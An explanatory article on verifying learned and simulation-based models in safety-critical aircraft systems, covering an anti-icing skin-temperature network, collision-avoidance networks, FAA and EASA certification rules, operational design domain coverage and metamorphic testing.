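# Verification of learned and simulation-based components in safety-critical aircraft systems

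## What is being verified, and what must it be shown to do?

Aircraft makers use computer models to predict how the systems of a new aircraft will behave. They base designs on these predictions and use some of them to show an aviation authority that the aircraft is safe. Most of the models are simulations built from the laws of physics. A growing number are learned models, usually neural networks, fitted to data. Manufacturers also intend some learned functions to run on board in flight. Verification means checking that such a model or function meets its requirements across the conditions the aircraft may encounter.

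One such model predicts the skin temperature of a heated wing. Jets often pipe hot air into the leading edge of the wing, and this anti-icing system works if the skin there stays warm enough that no ice forms. In *Physics-Guided Adversarial Machine Learning for Aircraft Systems Simulation*, Ben Braiek, Reid and Khomh (2022) used flight-test data from the aircraft maker Bombardier to train a neural network that predicts the skin temperature at two sensors on the wing. Its eight inputs are angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air), airspeed, altitude, outside air temperature, the pressure and temperature of the hot air at the wing root, and the positions of the slats and flaps, which are movable surfaces that add lift at low speed.

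The flight tests supplied only 90 usable data points. Each one requires steady conditions, and a pilot may have to fly for tens of minutes with the anti-icing system precisely configured to get it. Engineers can use the network to predict skin temperatures for flights nobody has made, which makes it both useful and dangerous. If it predicts a warm skin where the real one would freeze, they may accept a system that lets ice build up. A prediction that is too cold mostly costs money, in extra flight tests or an oversized system.

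### How the network works and how its error is counted

A neural network consists of layers of simple calculations. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum on. The anti-icing network changes negative sums to zero before passing them to the next layer. Doing this across many units lets the network represent curved relationships. The network has layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, with more than 40,000 weights in total.

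Training sets the weights by repeatedly comparing the network's predictions with the measured temperatures and adjusting every weight slightly to reduce the error. Ben Braiek and colleagues ran 300 passes through the data and added artificial variants of the 90 points to enlarge the training set. The task is called regression because the output is a quantity, not a category.

A network with that many weights can come close to memorising 90 points, so its error on the data that trained it means little. Engineers therefore hold back some measurements as test data. With so few flights, Ben Braiek and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation: they split the data into ten parts, trained on nine, tested on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. In each round about 81 flights train the network and 9 test it. The usual score is the root mean square error, or RMSE:

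$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2}$$

Here $\hat{y}_i$ is the predicted temperature at test point $i$, $y_i$ is the measured temperature, and $n$ is the number of test points. The result is in degrees. Squaring gives large errors more weight than small ones.

An average error can hide a large error at a single point. Suppose a model is exact at 89 of 90 points and 10 degrees wrong at the last. Its RMSE is about 1.05 degrees, which looks excellent, but the one bad point might be the coldest descent in the set. RMSE also does not measure error in conditions outside the test data. Ben Braiek and colleagues point out that measurements cannot replace a specification unless there is evidence that they match the conditions of real operation.

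### Simulations, surrogates and functions on board

Engineers traditionally predict the skin temperature with a physics-based simulation, writing equations for airflow and heat transfer and solving them for a given flight. They trust the result in large part because they can inspect every term. But a detailed simulation is expensive to build because it requires comprehensive knowledge of the aircraft and calibration against measurements. If the simulation is wrong, engineers will at best discover the fault in production or flight test, when changing the design costs most. A worse outcome is that the simulation was part of the evidence for safety, and nobody discovers the fault before the aircraft enters service.

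The anti-icing network is a surrogate model, a fast approximation of a slower simulation or, as here, of flight-test measurements. Engineers use it for the same purposes as a simulation, so an error has much the same consequences. But errors in the network are harder to notice, because a thermodynamics specialist can spot a wrong sign in a heat-transfer equation but not a wrong weight among 40,000.

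When a learned function runs on board, no engineer checks its output before it is used, so the consequences of an error depend on what the function does. Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, has a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that Collins chose this function for a first certification trial because an error would have minor consequences. The pilot makes the decision, and a poor recommendation would mostly waste fuel.

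An airborne collision avoidance system tracks nearby aircraft and advises the pilot how to avoid any that are about to come too close. ACAS X is the family of systems meant to succeed today's TCAS II. ACAS Xa advises pilots to climb or descend, and ACAS Xu, for uncrewed aircraft, adds left and right turns. Researchers try out verification methods on VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, simplified open-source systems inspired by early prototypes of ACAS Xa and ACAS Xu.

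Neural networks are used here to save memory. ACAS X chooses its advice from tables that score every possible advisory in every encounter, and the raw tables take up hundreds of gigabytes. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) compares this with a current flight management computer, which has 512 megabytes. A network trained to reproduce the tables can be small enough to fit, but if it reproduces them wrongly at some point, it could direct the pilot towards the other aircraft.

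### What an applicant has to show

An aircraft design needs a type certificate before aircraft of that type may enter service. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues it in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issues it in the European Union. The applicant, normally the manufacturer, must prove that the design complies with the rules. In the process described in the FAA's *How it Works* (2026), the authority first sets the certification basis, which is the set of rules the design must satisfy. The applicant then writes certification plans that name a means of compliance for each rule, which is the test, analysis, inspection or simulation that will show the design meets it. Once the authority has agreed to the plans, the applicant does the work and submits the data, and the authority checks the findings and oversees flight tests.

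EASA's procedure is much the same. Its *Aircraft certification* lists simulation alongside analysis, ground tests and flight tests as a way to demonstrate compliance, and the agency applies more scrutiny where it sees more risk. It allows five years to certify a large aircraft, with extensions if necessary. Each authority also reviews types that the other has certified, so a manufacturer that sells on both sides of the Atlantic has to satisfy both.

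In aircraft development, validation means checking that the requirements are complete and correct, and verification means checking that the design meets them. If a requirement says that the wing skin must stay above a certain temperature in icing conditions, validation would check whether that temperature is high enough and whether the stated conditions include a long descent. Verification would check whether a particular wing, with its hot-air supply, stays above that temperature. Machine-learning engineers, however, use "validation data" to mean the data on which they compare versions of a model during development, and simulation engineers "validate" a simulation by comparing it with measurements.

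The amount of evidence the authority requires depends on how severe the effects of a failure would be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a circular that describes one accepted way to comply with the main system safety rule, sorts failure conditions into five classes by their effect and gives a probability range for all but the mildest. The class also determines the development assurance level (DAL), a grade from A to E for how rigorous the development must be, as *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* describes for airborne software.

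| Class | Typical effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 or less | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margins, serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million or less | B |
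| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion or less | A |

The FAA does not ask for a probability calculation when a failure condition is minor. If the condition is catastrophic, the applicant must show more than a low calculated probability, because no single failure may cause the condition, however unlikely that failure is.

The figure of one in a billion has a rougher origin than its precision suggests. The FAA traces it to the certification of Concorde. British regulators of the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of these came from the design of aircraft systems, which gave a ceiling of one in 10 million hours for all such causes together. They then assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and shared the allowance equally:

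$$10^{-6} \times \frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{100} = 10^{-9}$$

The figure of one hundred did not come from a count. The FAA keeps the number because aircraft designed with it, together with engineering judgement and fail-safe design, have had an acceptable safety record. It does not treat the number as a target for accident rates.

The number was also designed for parts that break. The FAA defines a failure as an occurrence after which a component no longer functions as intended. Its definition of an error includes mistakes in requirements, design or implementation. Errors can cause failures but do not count as failures. A neural network that gives a wrong answer is usually still computing exactly what its weights specify, and every copy in the fleet will give the same wrong answer to the same input. How often that happens per flight hour depends on how often aircraft encounter such inputs,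 which is much harder to estimate than the wear of a valve.

Ordinary software has the same difficulty, and aviation addresses it with the DAL. Engineers used to find design errors by testing a system exhaustively. The FAA accepts that this is impossible or impractical for complex systems because nobody can list all the states or run all the tests. Applicants may instead rely on development assurance, which is planned, systematic work that gives enough confidence that errors have been found and corrected. The applicant proposes the levels and justifies them in its certification plan, according to the FAA's *AC 20-174* (2011). The Collins cruise adviser has level D. A collision avoidance function whose wrong advice could bring two aircraft together would need a much higher level.

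Levels of this kind apply to airborne components. The anti-icing network stays on the ground, so it has no failure condition of its own, and its importance depends on the conclusion it supports. For safety analyses, the FAA wants applicants to identify and justify their assumptions, data and techniques, and to add conservatism where they cannot validate something critical. An engineer who used the network to choose which test flights to run would need to show rather little, but one who used it to replace those flights would have to show that its predictions are accurate wherever the argument relies on them.

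### Why the trail from requirement to code breaks

DO-178C, the guidance that both authorities accept for airborne software, relies heavily on traceability. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), written for the FAA, reconstructs the reasoning behind DO-178C as an explicit argument. At level D, engineers show that the software's high-level requirements properly refine what the system needs, and that the finished program satisfies them. Level C adds a layer of detailed, low-level requirements between the high-level requirements and the program. If a requirement calls for a warning whenever the wing skin falls below a set temperature, a reviewer can trace it to the line of code that makes the comparison. The reviewer can also trace code back to requirements, and a line with no requirement behind it may be doing something the program should not do.

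In a learned model, individual weights cannot be traced to a requirement. The requirement might be that predictions stay within two degrees of the true temperature, but this doesn't explain why a given weight is 0.031 and not 0.035. The weight has that value because of the training data and the training procedure. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) states that the training process and the weights play the role of source code in a neural network, and that the requirements document specifies neither.

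Structural coverage, the share of code that tests have exercised, is one of the main measures of testing for conventional software, but it is also less useful for neural networks. Conventional code has branches that run only in rare circumstances, and engineers use coverage to find the ones no test has reached. A neural network does the same multiplications and additions for every input. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a single test case can therefore give 100% coverage, so engineers can't use the figure to identify which flight conditions remain untested.

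Once training is over and the weights are frozen, a network like the one for anti-icing returns the same temperature for the same flight every time. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* also blames non-determinism, on the grounds that the same input might give different outputs and repeating a test would therefore be inconclusive, but this does not apply to such models. Bezzecchi and colleagues more accurately describe the outputs of such systems as neither random nor unpredictable. The models lack a written statement, independent of the data, of what the output should be for each input.

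Existing standards still apply to the program that runs a frozen network on an aircraft computer. That program is ordinary software, and engineers can trace its code to a description of the network and check that it reproduces the trained model. The gap is between the requirements and the trained model. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that two industry reviews, in 2020 and 2021, found traditional development assurance insufficient on its own for machine learning. A dedicated standard, ED-324, was still in development in mid-2026.

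The gap matters more when engineers have no other source for the correct answer. For the collision avoidance networks, the original table holds the correct advisory for every encounter it lists, so engineers can compare the network with it entry by entry. The Collins network stands in for a slower conventional algorithm, which could in principle provide answers for the same kind of comparison. The anti-icing network can be checked against 90 measured points, but nobody knows the correct skin temperature in advance for any other flight.

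## Which operating conditions count as foreseeable, and how do they limit the test inputs?

The anti-icing network returns a skin temperature for any eight input numbers, including combinations that could not occur in flight. A wrong answer for an impossible combination is no reason to reject the network, so engineers have to decide which flights it must handle before they test it. They start from the rule that governs the aircraft's own systems.

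### What the rules require

Until 2024, the main US system safety rule, section 25.1309, required equipment to perform its intended functions "under any foreseeable operating condition" (text still shown in LegalFix's online copy, *§ 25.1309*). The FAA (2024) changed the rule that August. Equipment must now "perform as intended under the airplane operating and environmental conditions" if certification or operating rules require the equipment, or if its improper functioning would reduce safety. The change took effect on 26 September, according to Aviation Daily's *New FAA Safety Rules Address Long-Standing NTSB Concerns* (2024). A certification basis normally consists of the rules in force when the manufacturer applied, so the older wording still governs many aircraft, and engineers still speak of foreseeable conditions.

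EASA's specifications for large aeroplanes, CS-25, set the same test in paragraph CS 25.1309(a)(1), and the FAA adjusted its draft to match. The two still differ slightly on equipment that has no safety role. EASA says it must not be a source of danger, while the FAA says it must not reduce safety, whether it works normally or not. The FAA considers the two phrases equivalent. Boeing and two industry associations asked the FAA to confine the main requirement to equipment necessary for safe operation. The FAA refused because this would have left out systems whose failure affects safety. An optional learned function such as the Collins cruise adviser therefore falls under the requirement if its errors could reduce safety even slightly.

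The older phrase did not specify what an applicant had to foresee, but the FAA's circular *AC 25.1309-1B* explains the new one more precisely. Operating conditions include the full normal envelope in the aircraft's flight manual and any changes to it under abnormal or emergency procedures. Environmental conditions include the turbulence, lightning, precipitation and strong radio fields that crews can reasonably expect to meet. Applicants need not consider weather more severe than the limits established by certification standards and precedent, but they must consider conditions inside the aircraft, such as vibration, heat from nearby equipment and variations in fluid pressure. For the anti-icing system, these would include changes in the pressure and temperature of the hot-air supply, which are two of the network's inputs.

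### Flight envelopes and icing envelopes

Physical limits set the edges of the flight envelope. An aircraft that flies too slowly stalls, because its wing no longer produces enough lift. One that flies too fast risks structural damage or loss of control. Manufacturers state the upper limit as a maximum operating speed, VMO, at lower altitudes, and as a maximum Mach number, MMO, a fraction of the speed of sound, at higher ones. Extending the flaps lowers both ends of the speed range, because the aircraft can fly more slowly without stalling but the flaps and their supports cannot take the air loads of fast flight. The US rules cover these matters in separate sections on the flight manoeuvring envelope, design airspeeds and high-lift devices, as listed in a copy from ANAC, Brazil's aviation authority.

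Appendix C to the US rules for large aircraft defines icing clouds by their liquid water content, droplet size, temperature and altitude. It does not cover supercooled large drops, which are drizzle or rain that stays liquid below 0 °C until it hits something. In 1994 an ATR 72 crashed at Roselawn, Indiana, after flying in such drops, and all 68 people on board died. Twenty years later, the FAA adopted Appendix O to cover these drops.

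No applicant can fly every point of an icing envelope. Ben Braiek and colleagues describe how engineers instead use critical point analysis to find the conditions that are hardest on the system in holding, descent, approach, climb and cruise, and then demonstrate the system under those conditions. This keeps the number of expensive test flights low, but it also leaves a learned model with few examples between the extremes.

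None of the anti-icing network's eight inputs describes the cloud, so an icing envelope's altitude and temperature limits can restrict the test inputs, but its limits on water content and droplet size cannot. For a given flight condition, the network predicts the same skin temperature in a thin cloud as in a heavy one, and no choice of test inputs can show the effect of the heavier cloud.

### Turning an envelope into constraints

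The simplest way to limit test inputs is to give each input variable its own range, but this allows many combinations that the aircraft cannot fly, such as the lowest altitude with the highest airspeed. Ben Braiek and colleagues therefore also use the flight envelopes to derive allowed pairs of altitude and airspeed, and of altitude and outside temperature. They tighten the airspeed limits when slats or flaps are extended. A generated input is a valid test only if it satisfies all these constraints. They also build the constraints into the search for test inputs to raise the share that are valid.

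Consider a candidate input with an altitude of 10,000 ft, a true airspeed of 250 knots, a total air temperature of −5 °C, slats out and flaps at 20 degrees. An engineer has to convert two of these numbers before checking them. True airspeed is the aircraft's actual speed through the air, but speed limits usually apply to calibrated airspeed, which reflects the pressure of the oncoming air and is lower than true airspeed at altitude. Total air temperature includes the heating that occurs when moving air comes to rest against a probe. The temperature of the undisturbed air is lower:

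$$T_{\text{air}} = T_{\text{total}} - \frac{V^2}{2c_p} \approx -5 - \frac{129^2}{2 \times 1005} \approx -13\ ^\circ\text{C}$$

Here $V$ is the true airspeed in metres per second and $c_p$ is the heat capacity of air in joules per kilogram per degree. At that temperature and altitude, the calibrated airspeed is about 220 knots. The limits below are illustrative and roughly what a business jet might have.

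| Check | Assumed limit | Candidate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude and airspeed | 130 to 320 knots calibrated at 10,000 ft | 220 knots | Pass |
| Altitude and air temperature | −45 to +30 °C at 10,000 ft | −13 °C | Pass |
| Airspeed with flaps at 20 degrees | At most 210 knots calibrated | 220 knots | Fail |

The candidate is invalid, although each of its values is unremarkable on its own. The same flight would pass with slats and flaps retracted. It would also pass with flaps out at a true airspeed of 235 knots, which is about 206 knots calibrated. An engineer who forgot the conversion and compared 235 with the limit of 210 would wrongly reject that flight.

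An input can also pass all three checks and still be impossible, because the constraints that Ben Braiek and colleagues list do not link angle of attack to airspeed. In steady level flight, lift equals weight, so an aircraft of a given weight and configuration has one angle of attack for each speed. If a search raises the calibrated airspeed from 150 to 250 knots without changing the angle of attack, lift grows by a factor of about $(250/150)^2 \approx 2.8$. The aircraft would pull up sharply, but the network models only steady flight.

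### Operational domain and operational design domain

EASA uses two terms for the conditions that an applicant must state. The operational domain is the set of conditions in which the whole system must work as intended. For a collision avoidance system, this means the conditions in which the sensors, computer, displays and advice must work together. The operational design domain (ODD) gives the range and distribution of each operating parameter for the learned component inside that system, along with any dependencies between parameters, such as a speed limit that depends on flap position.

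If a component's ODD is narrower than the operational domain, something else has to handle the remaining conditions, and a monitor may have to detect in flight when the component has left its ODD. The ODD may also contain parameters that a description of the whole system would omit. For instance, a collision avoidance network takes its previous advice as an input.

### Impossible, improbable and overlooked inputs

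Engineers can safely leave out inputs that are impossible. A large jet cannot hold level flight at 40,000 ft and 100 knots calibrated, so it does not matter what a model predicts there. Improbable inputs are different. The FAA's circular gives probabilities that applicants may use in safety calculations without further justification:

- Icing within Appendix C has a probability of 1, meaning that applicants must assume the aircraft will meet it.
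- An aircraft meets the large drops of Appendix O about once in 100 flight hours.
- Crews exceed VMO or MMO on about one flight in 500, by the more recent of two estimates.
- A gust at the design limit occurs about once in 100,000 flight hours.

An aircraft is approved to fly only within its operating envelope, but aircraft do go beyond it. A fleet that makes 1,000 flights a day would exceed its maximum speed about twice a day. For some conditions, including air colder than −70 °C, the FAA has no accepted probability, so an applicant who wants to use a value below 1 has to justify it.

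A model must still handle the conditions that these numbers show to be rare. An applicant uses the numbers to calculate how often equipment will fail just when the aircraft needs it. If large drops occur once in 100 hours and a heater fails independently once in 10 million hours, the two coincide about once in a billion hours. But if a network gives wrong answers in large drops, its error occurs once in 100 hours, without any other failure.

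Overlooked inputs are those that can occur but that nobody has listed. Ben Braiek and colleagues record the slat position as one of two values, which suits normal flight, but a slat can also jam halfway. If the flight manual includes a procedure for continuing with a jammed slat, those flights belong to the operating conditions that the FAA's circular describes, yet a search limited to two slat positions will never generate inputs for them.

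Constraints that are too loose produce counterexamples that no aircraft will ever meet. Engineers waste time on them, and a network retrained on them may fit impossible flights at the expense of real ones. But engineers can usually recognize these counterexamples as unrealistic. Constraints that are too tight are harder to notice because the excluded conditions never appear in the results. This is a particular danger when engineers base the limits on their existing data, since the tests then cover only conditions the network was trained on. If it is unclear whether a condition can occur, it is safer to keep it in the tests.

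### The DLR coverage method

EASA wants the test data to cover the whole ODD but does not say how an applicant should measure coverage. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) propose a five-step method for measuring it in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (2026).

Engineers start by grouping parameters that describe similar things. They might merge the type and intensity of precipitation into one parameter, which reduces the number of combinations. But a group can hide an important distinction. Rain and freezing rain of equal intensity, for example, have very different effects on a wing. Stefani and colleagues recommend temporarily splitting the groups again to check that no new dangerous behaviour appears.

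Engineers next analyze how the parameters depend on each other. Some dependencies are physical, and engineers can write them as equations. Others are statistical, and engineers have to estimate them from data. One tool for this is the vine copula, which builds a joint distribution from many pairwise relationships. Vine copulas show which combinations are unlikely but do not rule any out, so they do not reduce the number of combinations to test if the authority requires tests to cover all of them.

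In the constraint step, engineers use the physical relationships to remove combinations that cannot occur or cannot be dangerous. They may also remove very unlikely combinations, but only if the certification authority agrees to the weaker standard. They keep combinations whose relevance is uncertain.

Engineers then divide each parameter's range into bins, with narrower bins where small changes matter more for safety. Wide bins can hide dangerous gaps, but narrowing them increases the work. This method requires parameters that are continuous or at least have a natural order, so categories with no natural order need separate treatment.

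Coverage testing compares the remaining combinations of bins with the tests already run:

$$r_{\text{cov}} = \frac{\text{required combinations that contain at least one test}}{\text{all required combinations}}$$

The method requires $r_{\text{cov}} = 1$. If the value is lower, the software lists the missing combinations, engineers turn them into new test scenarios, and the count is repeated.

### What the VerticalCAS trial covered

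Stefani and colleagues tried the method on VerticalCAS, the simplified climb-or-descend adviser. Its ODD has five variables. The "own aircraft" receives the advice, and the "intruder" is the other aircraft.

| Variable | Range | Bins at first | Bins used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height of intruder relative to own aircraft | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Vertical speed of own aircraft | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
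| Vertical speed of intruder | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advisory | 9 possible values | 9 | 1 |

The full set of bins has 55,296,000 combinations. The last column uses one bin each for the intruder's vertical speed and the previous advisory, which leaves 192,000 combinations, a cut of 99.7%. The stated reasons are that the intruder flew level in the scenarios under study, and that the previous advisory keeps advice consistent and does not describe the positions of the aircraft.

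Two constraints then shrink the space further. The first removes encounters in which the aircraft are too far apart vertically to come within 100 ft in the time left, even if the own aircraft closes the gap at its maximum rate. With $\tau$ seconds to go, the largest height difference that still counts is

$$h_{\max}(\tau) = \min\left(1500,\ 100 + \tfrac{3200}{60}\,\tau\right)\ \text{ft}$$

At 10 seconds this is 633 ft, and beyond about 26 seconds all heights in the range count. The other constraint removes encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart, such as when the own aircraft is below the intruder and descending. Together the constraints reduce the number of combinations by 60.2%, to 76,416.

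The researchers found that 1.97 million rows of data from their earlier simulations covered only 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations (3.36%), with about 300 rows for each combination reached. The constraints discard more than two thirds of those 6,455. The remaining 2,001 are only 2.62% of the 76,416 combinations still required.

That leaves 74,415 combinations without a test. Nobody had designed the earlier simulations for coverage, so the low figure is not a serious fault. It does show that the size of a data set is a poor guide to how many combinations it covers. Covering the rest should take far fewer than 74,415 new simulations, because a single encounter passes through many combinations as the time to closest approach decreases.

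The trial divided each parameter's range into bins of equal width and left out the grouping and statistical-dependency steps, which Stefani and colleagues designed for larger ODDs. They call the trial a proof of concept and leave larger ODDs to future work.

### Does the reduction lose anything that matters?

Stefani and colleagues state that the reduction discards no safety-relevant combination. The height limit supports this as long as the intruder flies level, but the rule about diverging aircraft does not. For example, if the intruder is 30 ft above an own aircraft that is descending at 300 ft/min, with 5 seconds to closest approach, the rule removes the encounter because the aircraft are moving apart. But the own aircraft descends only 25 ft in those 5 seconds, so the two pass 55 ft apart, within the 100 ft that the paper uses to define a near mid-air collision. When the calculation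 is repeated for the midpoint of each discarded combination, more than 400 end within 100 ft.

These cases would be easy to put back. A harder problem is that the two constraints make different assumptions about the pilot. The height limit allows the own aircraft to change its vertical speed, but the rule about diverging aircraft assumes that it won't. The tests are meant to show whether the network gives good advice, and bad advice can make a safe encounter dangerous. Suppose the intruder is 300 ft above, the own aircraft is descending at 500 ft/min and 20 seconds remain. If neither aircraft changes its vertical speed, they pass 467 ft apart. If the network wrongly tells the pilot to climb, and five seconds later the aircraft is climbing at 1,500 ft/min, they pass about 33 ft apart. A network that makes this mistake could pass every test the method requires.

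Most of the 60% cut depends on the weaker rule, the one about diverging aircraft. The published totals are consistent with the height limit removing 39,168 combinations and this rule removing half of the rest, or 76,416. Without that rule, the cut would be about 20%, leaving 152,832 combinations to test.

The earlier and much larger cut also rests on a choice about scope rather than a proof. The stated ODD includes intruders that climb or descend at up to 3,200 ft/min. The height limit excludes an intruder 1,000 ft above with 10 seconds to go, because the limit there is 633 ft. But if the intruder descends at 3,000 ft/min while the own aircraft climbs at the same rate, they close the 1,000 ft in those 10 seconds. Stefani and colleagues note that the formula should add the two aircraft's maximum rates when both can manoeuvre, but their trial doesn't do so. The network also takes the previous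 advisory as an input. With only one bin for it, tests could reach full coverage without ever checking how the network reverses an earlier instruction.

The method is still usable despite these problems. Every exclusion is written as a rule, so an outsider can check it with a few lines of arithmetic, which is not possible when a test team just leaves conditions out. An authority that accepted the method would still have to review each constraint, and a sensible default would be to ask what happens if the component under test gives the worst possible output.

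Full coverage would not show that the network is correct either, as Stefani and colleagues admit. A combination counts as covered once a single test falls inside it, even if the network's advice was wrong. Each combination spans 30 ft of height, 200 ft/min of vertical speed and one second, and the network may give both good and bad advice within that range. The researchers cite a model by the software engineer Jeffrey Voas, in which a test reveals a fault only if it runs the faulty part, the fault corrupts the program's state, and the corruption reaches the output. Covering a combination meets only the first condition.

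### Hulls, densities and Latin hypercubes

Other measures avoid bins. Stefani and colleagues summarise a 2024 comparison by Hirschle and colleagues that included the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the data points. The hull gives a clear boundary but ignores gaps inside it. If all test flights were either low and slow or high and fast, the hull would include the untested conditions in between. It also scales badly with the number of inputs. A box with eight inputs has 256 corners, and the hull fills the box only if there is a data point at every corner, but the anti-icing data set has only 90 points.

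Another option is to draw a sphere around each point and add up the volumes. The result depends heavily on the chosen radius, and because spheres overlap, the total can exceed 100%. Hirschle and colleagues prefer kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on each data point and adds the bumps together. The sum is low where data are scarce, so engineers can see where to test next. A density estimate can therefore direct testing well, but engineers still have to choose the width of the bumps and decide how low is too low, so the method gives no natural threshold for declaring the ODD covered.

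Latin hypercube sampling chooses test points but does not measure their coverage. To choose 90 points, an engineer divides the range of each input into 90 slices and arranges the points so that every slice contains exactly one. This spreads a small number of tests evenly over each input, but it covers few combinations of inputs. Two inputs with 90 slices each form 8,100 cells, and the 90 points reach about 1% of them. Discarding points that fall outside the flight envelope also leaves some slices empty.

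EASA and Collins Aerospace suggested this kind of sampling in a 2023 report, together with a check that each subdivision of the ODD holds enough examples. Stefani and colleagues object that EASA and Collins tried the check only on a small grid of mission patterns and operating environments, and judged the result by eye. Their own criterion is stricter and easier to audit, but the number of combinations to cover grows quickly. With ten bins for each of the anti-icing network's six continuous inputs, two slat positions and, say, three flap positions, there are 6 million combinations. Even if constraints removed 99% of them, the 90 test flights could cover at most 0.15% of the rest. An engineer could bring coverage to 100% within minutes by running the network on one invented input in each remaining combination, but this wouldn't compare any new predictions with measurements.

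## How can a model be tested for physical plausibility when the right answer is unknown?

For any flight outside the 90 measured ones, engineers have no correct skin temperature to compare with the anti-icing network's prediction. Much ordinary software also lacks a source of correct answers, or test oracle, and software engineers call this the oracle problem. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed working around it by running a program on several related inputs and checking whether the outputs are consistent with one another.

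Suppose a program finds the shortest route between two towns on a map without one-way streets. On a large map, it is hard to confirm that a 34 km route is the shortest. But the shortest route back must be equally long, so if the program gives 37 km for the return journey, at least one of its answers is wrong. Chen and colleagues planted an error in a program of this kind and showed that such comparisons reveal it.

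A metamorphic relation is a rule of this type. *Gimitest* (2026), which describes a tool for testing learned control policies, defines it in a form that amounts to

$$r_{\text{in}}(x, \hat{x}) \;\Rightarrow\; r_{\text{out}}\big(f(x), f(\hat{x})\big)$$

Here $f$ is the program, and $x$ and $\hat{x}$ are two inputs. If the inputs are related in the stated way, the outputs must be too. A correct program satisfies all valid relations, but an incorrect program can satisfy them too. For example, a route finder that doubled every distance would still give the same length for a route in both directions.

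Metamorphic testing is attractive because, as *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) points out, testers can generate huge numbers of cases without checking any answer by hand. Researchers have also used it on simulated drones, according to *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025).

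### The physics of the two Bombardier networks

Ben Braiek and colleagues wrote relations of this kind, which they call sensitivity rules, for two networks trained on Bombardier flight-test data. Each rule gives the direction in which an output must move when certain inputs change.

Another network, tested in addition to the anti-icing network, predicts angle of attack from calibrated airspeed, aircraft weight, slat position and flap position. It had 1,338 steady flight points to learn from, because speed, altitude and weight often hold steady during ordinary test flying.

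Its rules follow from the fact that lift equals weight in steady, nearly level flight. At small angles, lift grows roughly in proportion to angle of attack, so

$$\alpha \approx \alpha_0 + \frac{W}{q\,S\,k}$$

where $\alpha$ is the angle of attack, $\alpha_0$ the angle at which the wing produces no lift, $W$ the weight, $S$ the wing area and $k$ a constant for the lift gained per degree. The pressure of the oncoming air, $q$, grows roughly with the square of calibrated airspeed. A heavier aircraft therefore needs a larger angle, and a faster one needs a smaller angle. Extended slats and flaps give more lift at the same angle, so they also reduce the angle needed. Ben Braiek and colleagues combine these effects into one rule: if speed falls, weight rises, and flaps and slats retract, the predicted angle must rise. A second rule covers the opposite changes.

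The anti-icing rules come from heat exchange between the hot air inside the wing and the cold air outside. They apply while the system is on.

| Input that increases | Skin temperature | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature of the hot air at the wing root | Rises | The supply brings more heat |
| Pressure of the hot air at the wing root | Rises | More hot air flows through the wing |
| Total air temperature | Rises | The skin loses less heat to warmer outside air |
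| Altitude | Rises | Thinner air carries less heat away |
| True airspeed | Falls | Faster air carries more heat away |
| Angle of attack | Falls | The air accelerates more over the upper wing, changing pressures and temperatures there |

A simple heat balance shows how the first five fit together. In steady flight, the skin gains heat from inside as fast as it loses heat outside:

$$h_{\text{in}}\,(T_{\text{root}} - T_{\text{skin}}) = h_{\text{out}}\,(T_{\text{skin}} - T_{\text{total}}) \quad\Rightarrow\quad T_{\text{skin}} = \frac{h_{\text{in}}\,T_{\text{root}} + h_{\text{out}}\,T_{\text{total}}}{h_{\text{in}} + h_{\text{out}}}$$

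The skin temperature is a weighted average of the supply temperature and the total air temperature. Higher supply pressure increases $h_{\text{in}}$, which moves the skin temperature closer to the supply temperature. Higher airspeed increases $h_{\text{out}}$, which moves it closer to the total air temperature, while higher altitude reduces $h_{\text{out}}$. This approximation is rough because it ignores the water that hits the wing and evaporates, but it gives the right direction for each effect.

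When the system is off, no hot air flows, so the supply temperature has no effect and the skin settles at the total air temperature. Speed and altitude affect the skin only through the total air temperature, so Ben Braiek and colleagues drop supply temperature, speed and altitude from the rules for that case.

### From a rule to a test

Each test starts from a measured flight $x$ and changes some of its inputs to make a synthetic flight $\hat{x}$, which must also lie within the flight envelope. The network predicts an output for both. In a directional test, the second prediction should be higher or lower than the first, depending on the rule. In an invariance test, it should be about the same. Ben Braiek and colleagues measure how badly a pair of predictions breaks the rule with a deviation:

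$$\text{dev}(x, \hat{x}) = \begin{cases} f(x) - f(\hat{x}) & \text{if the output should rise} \\ f(\hat{x}) - f(x) & \text{if the output should fall} \\ |f(x) - f(\hat{x})| & \text{if the output should stay constant} \end{cases}$$

The network fails the test if the deviation exceeds a tolerance set by domain experts.

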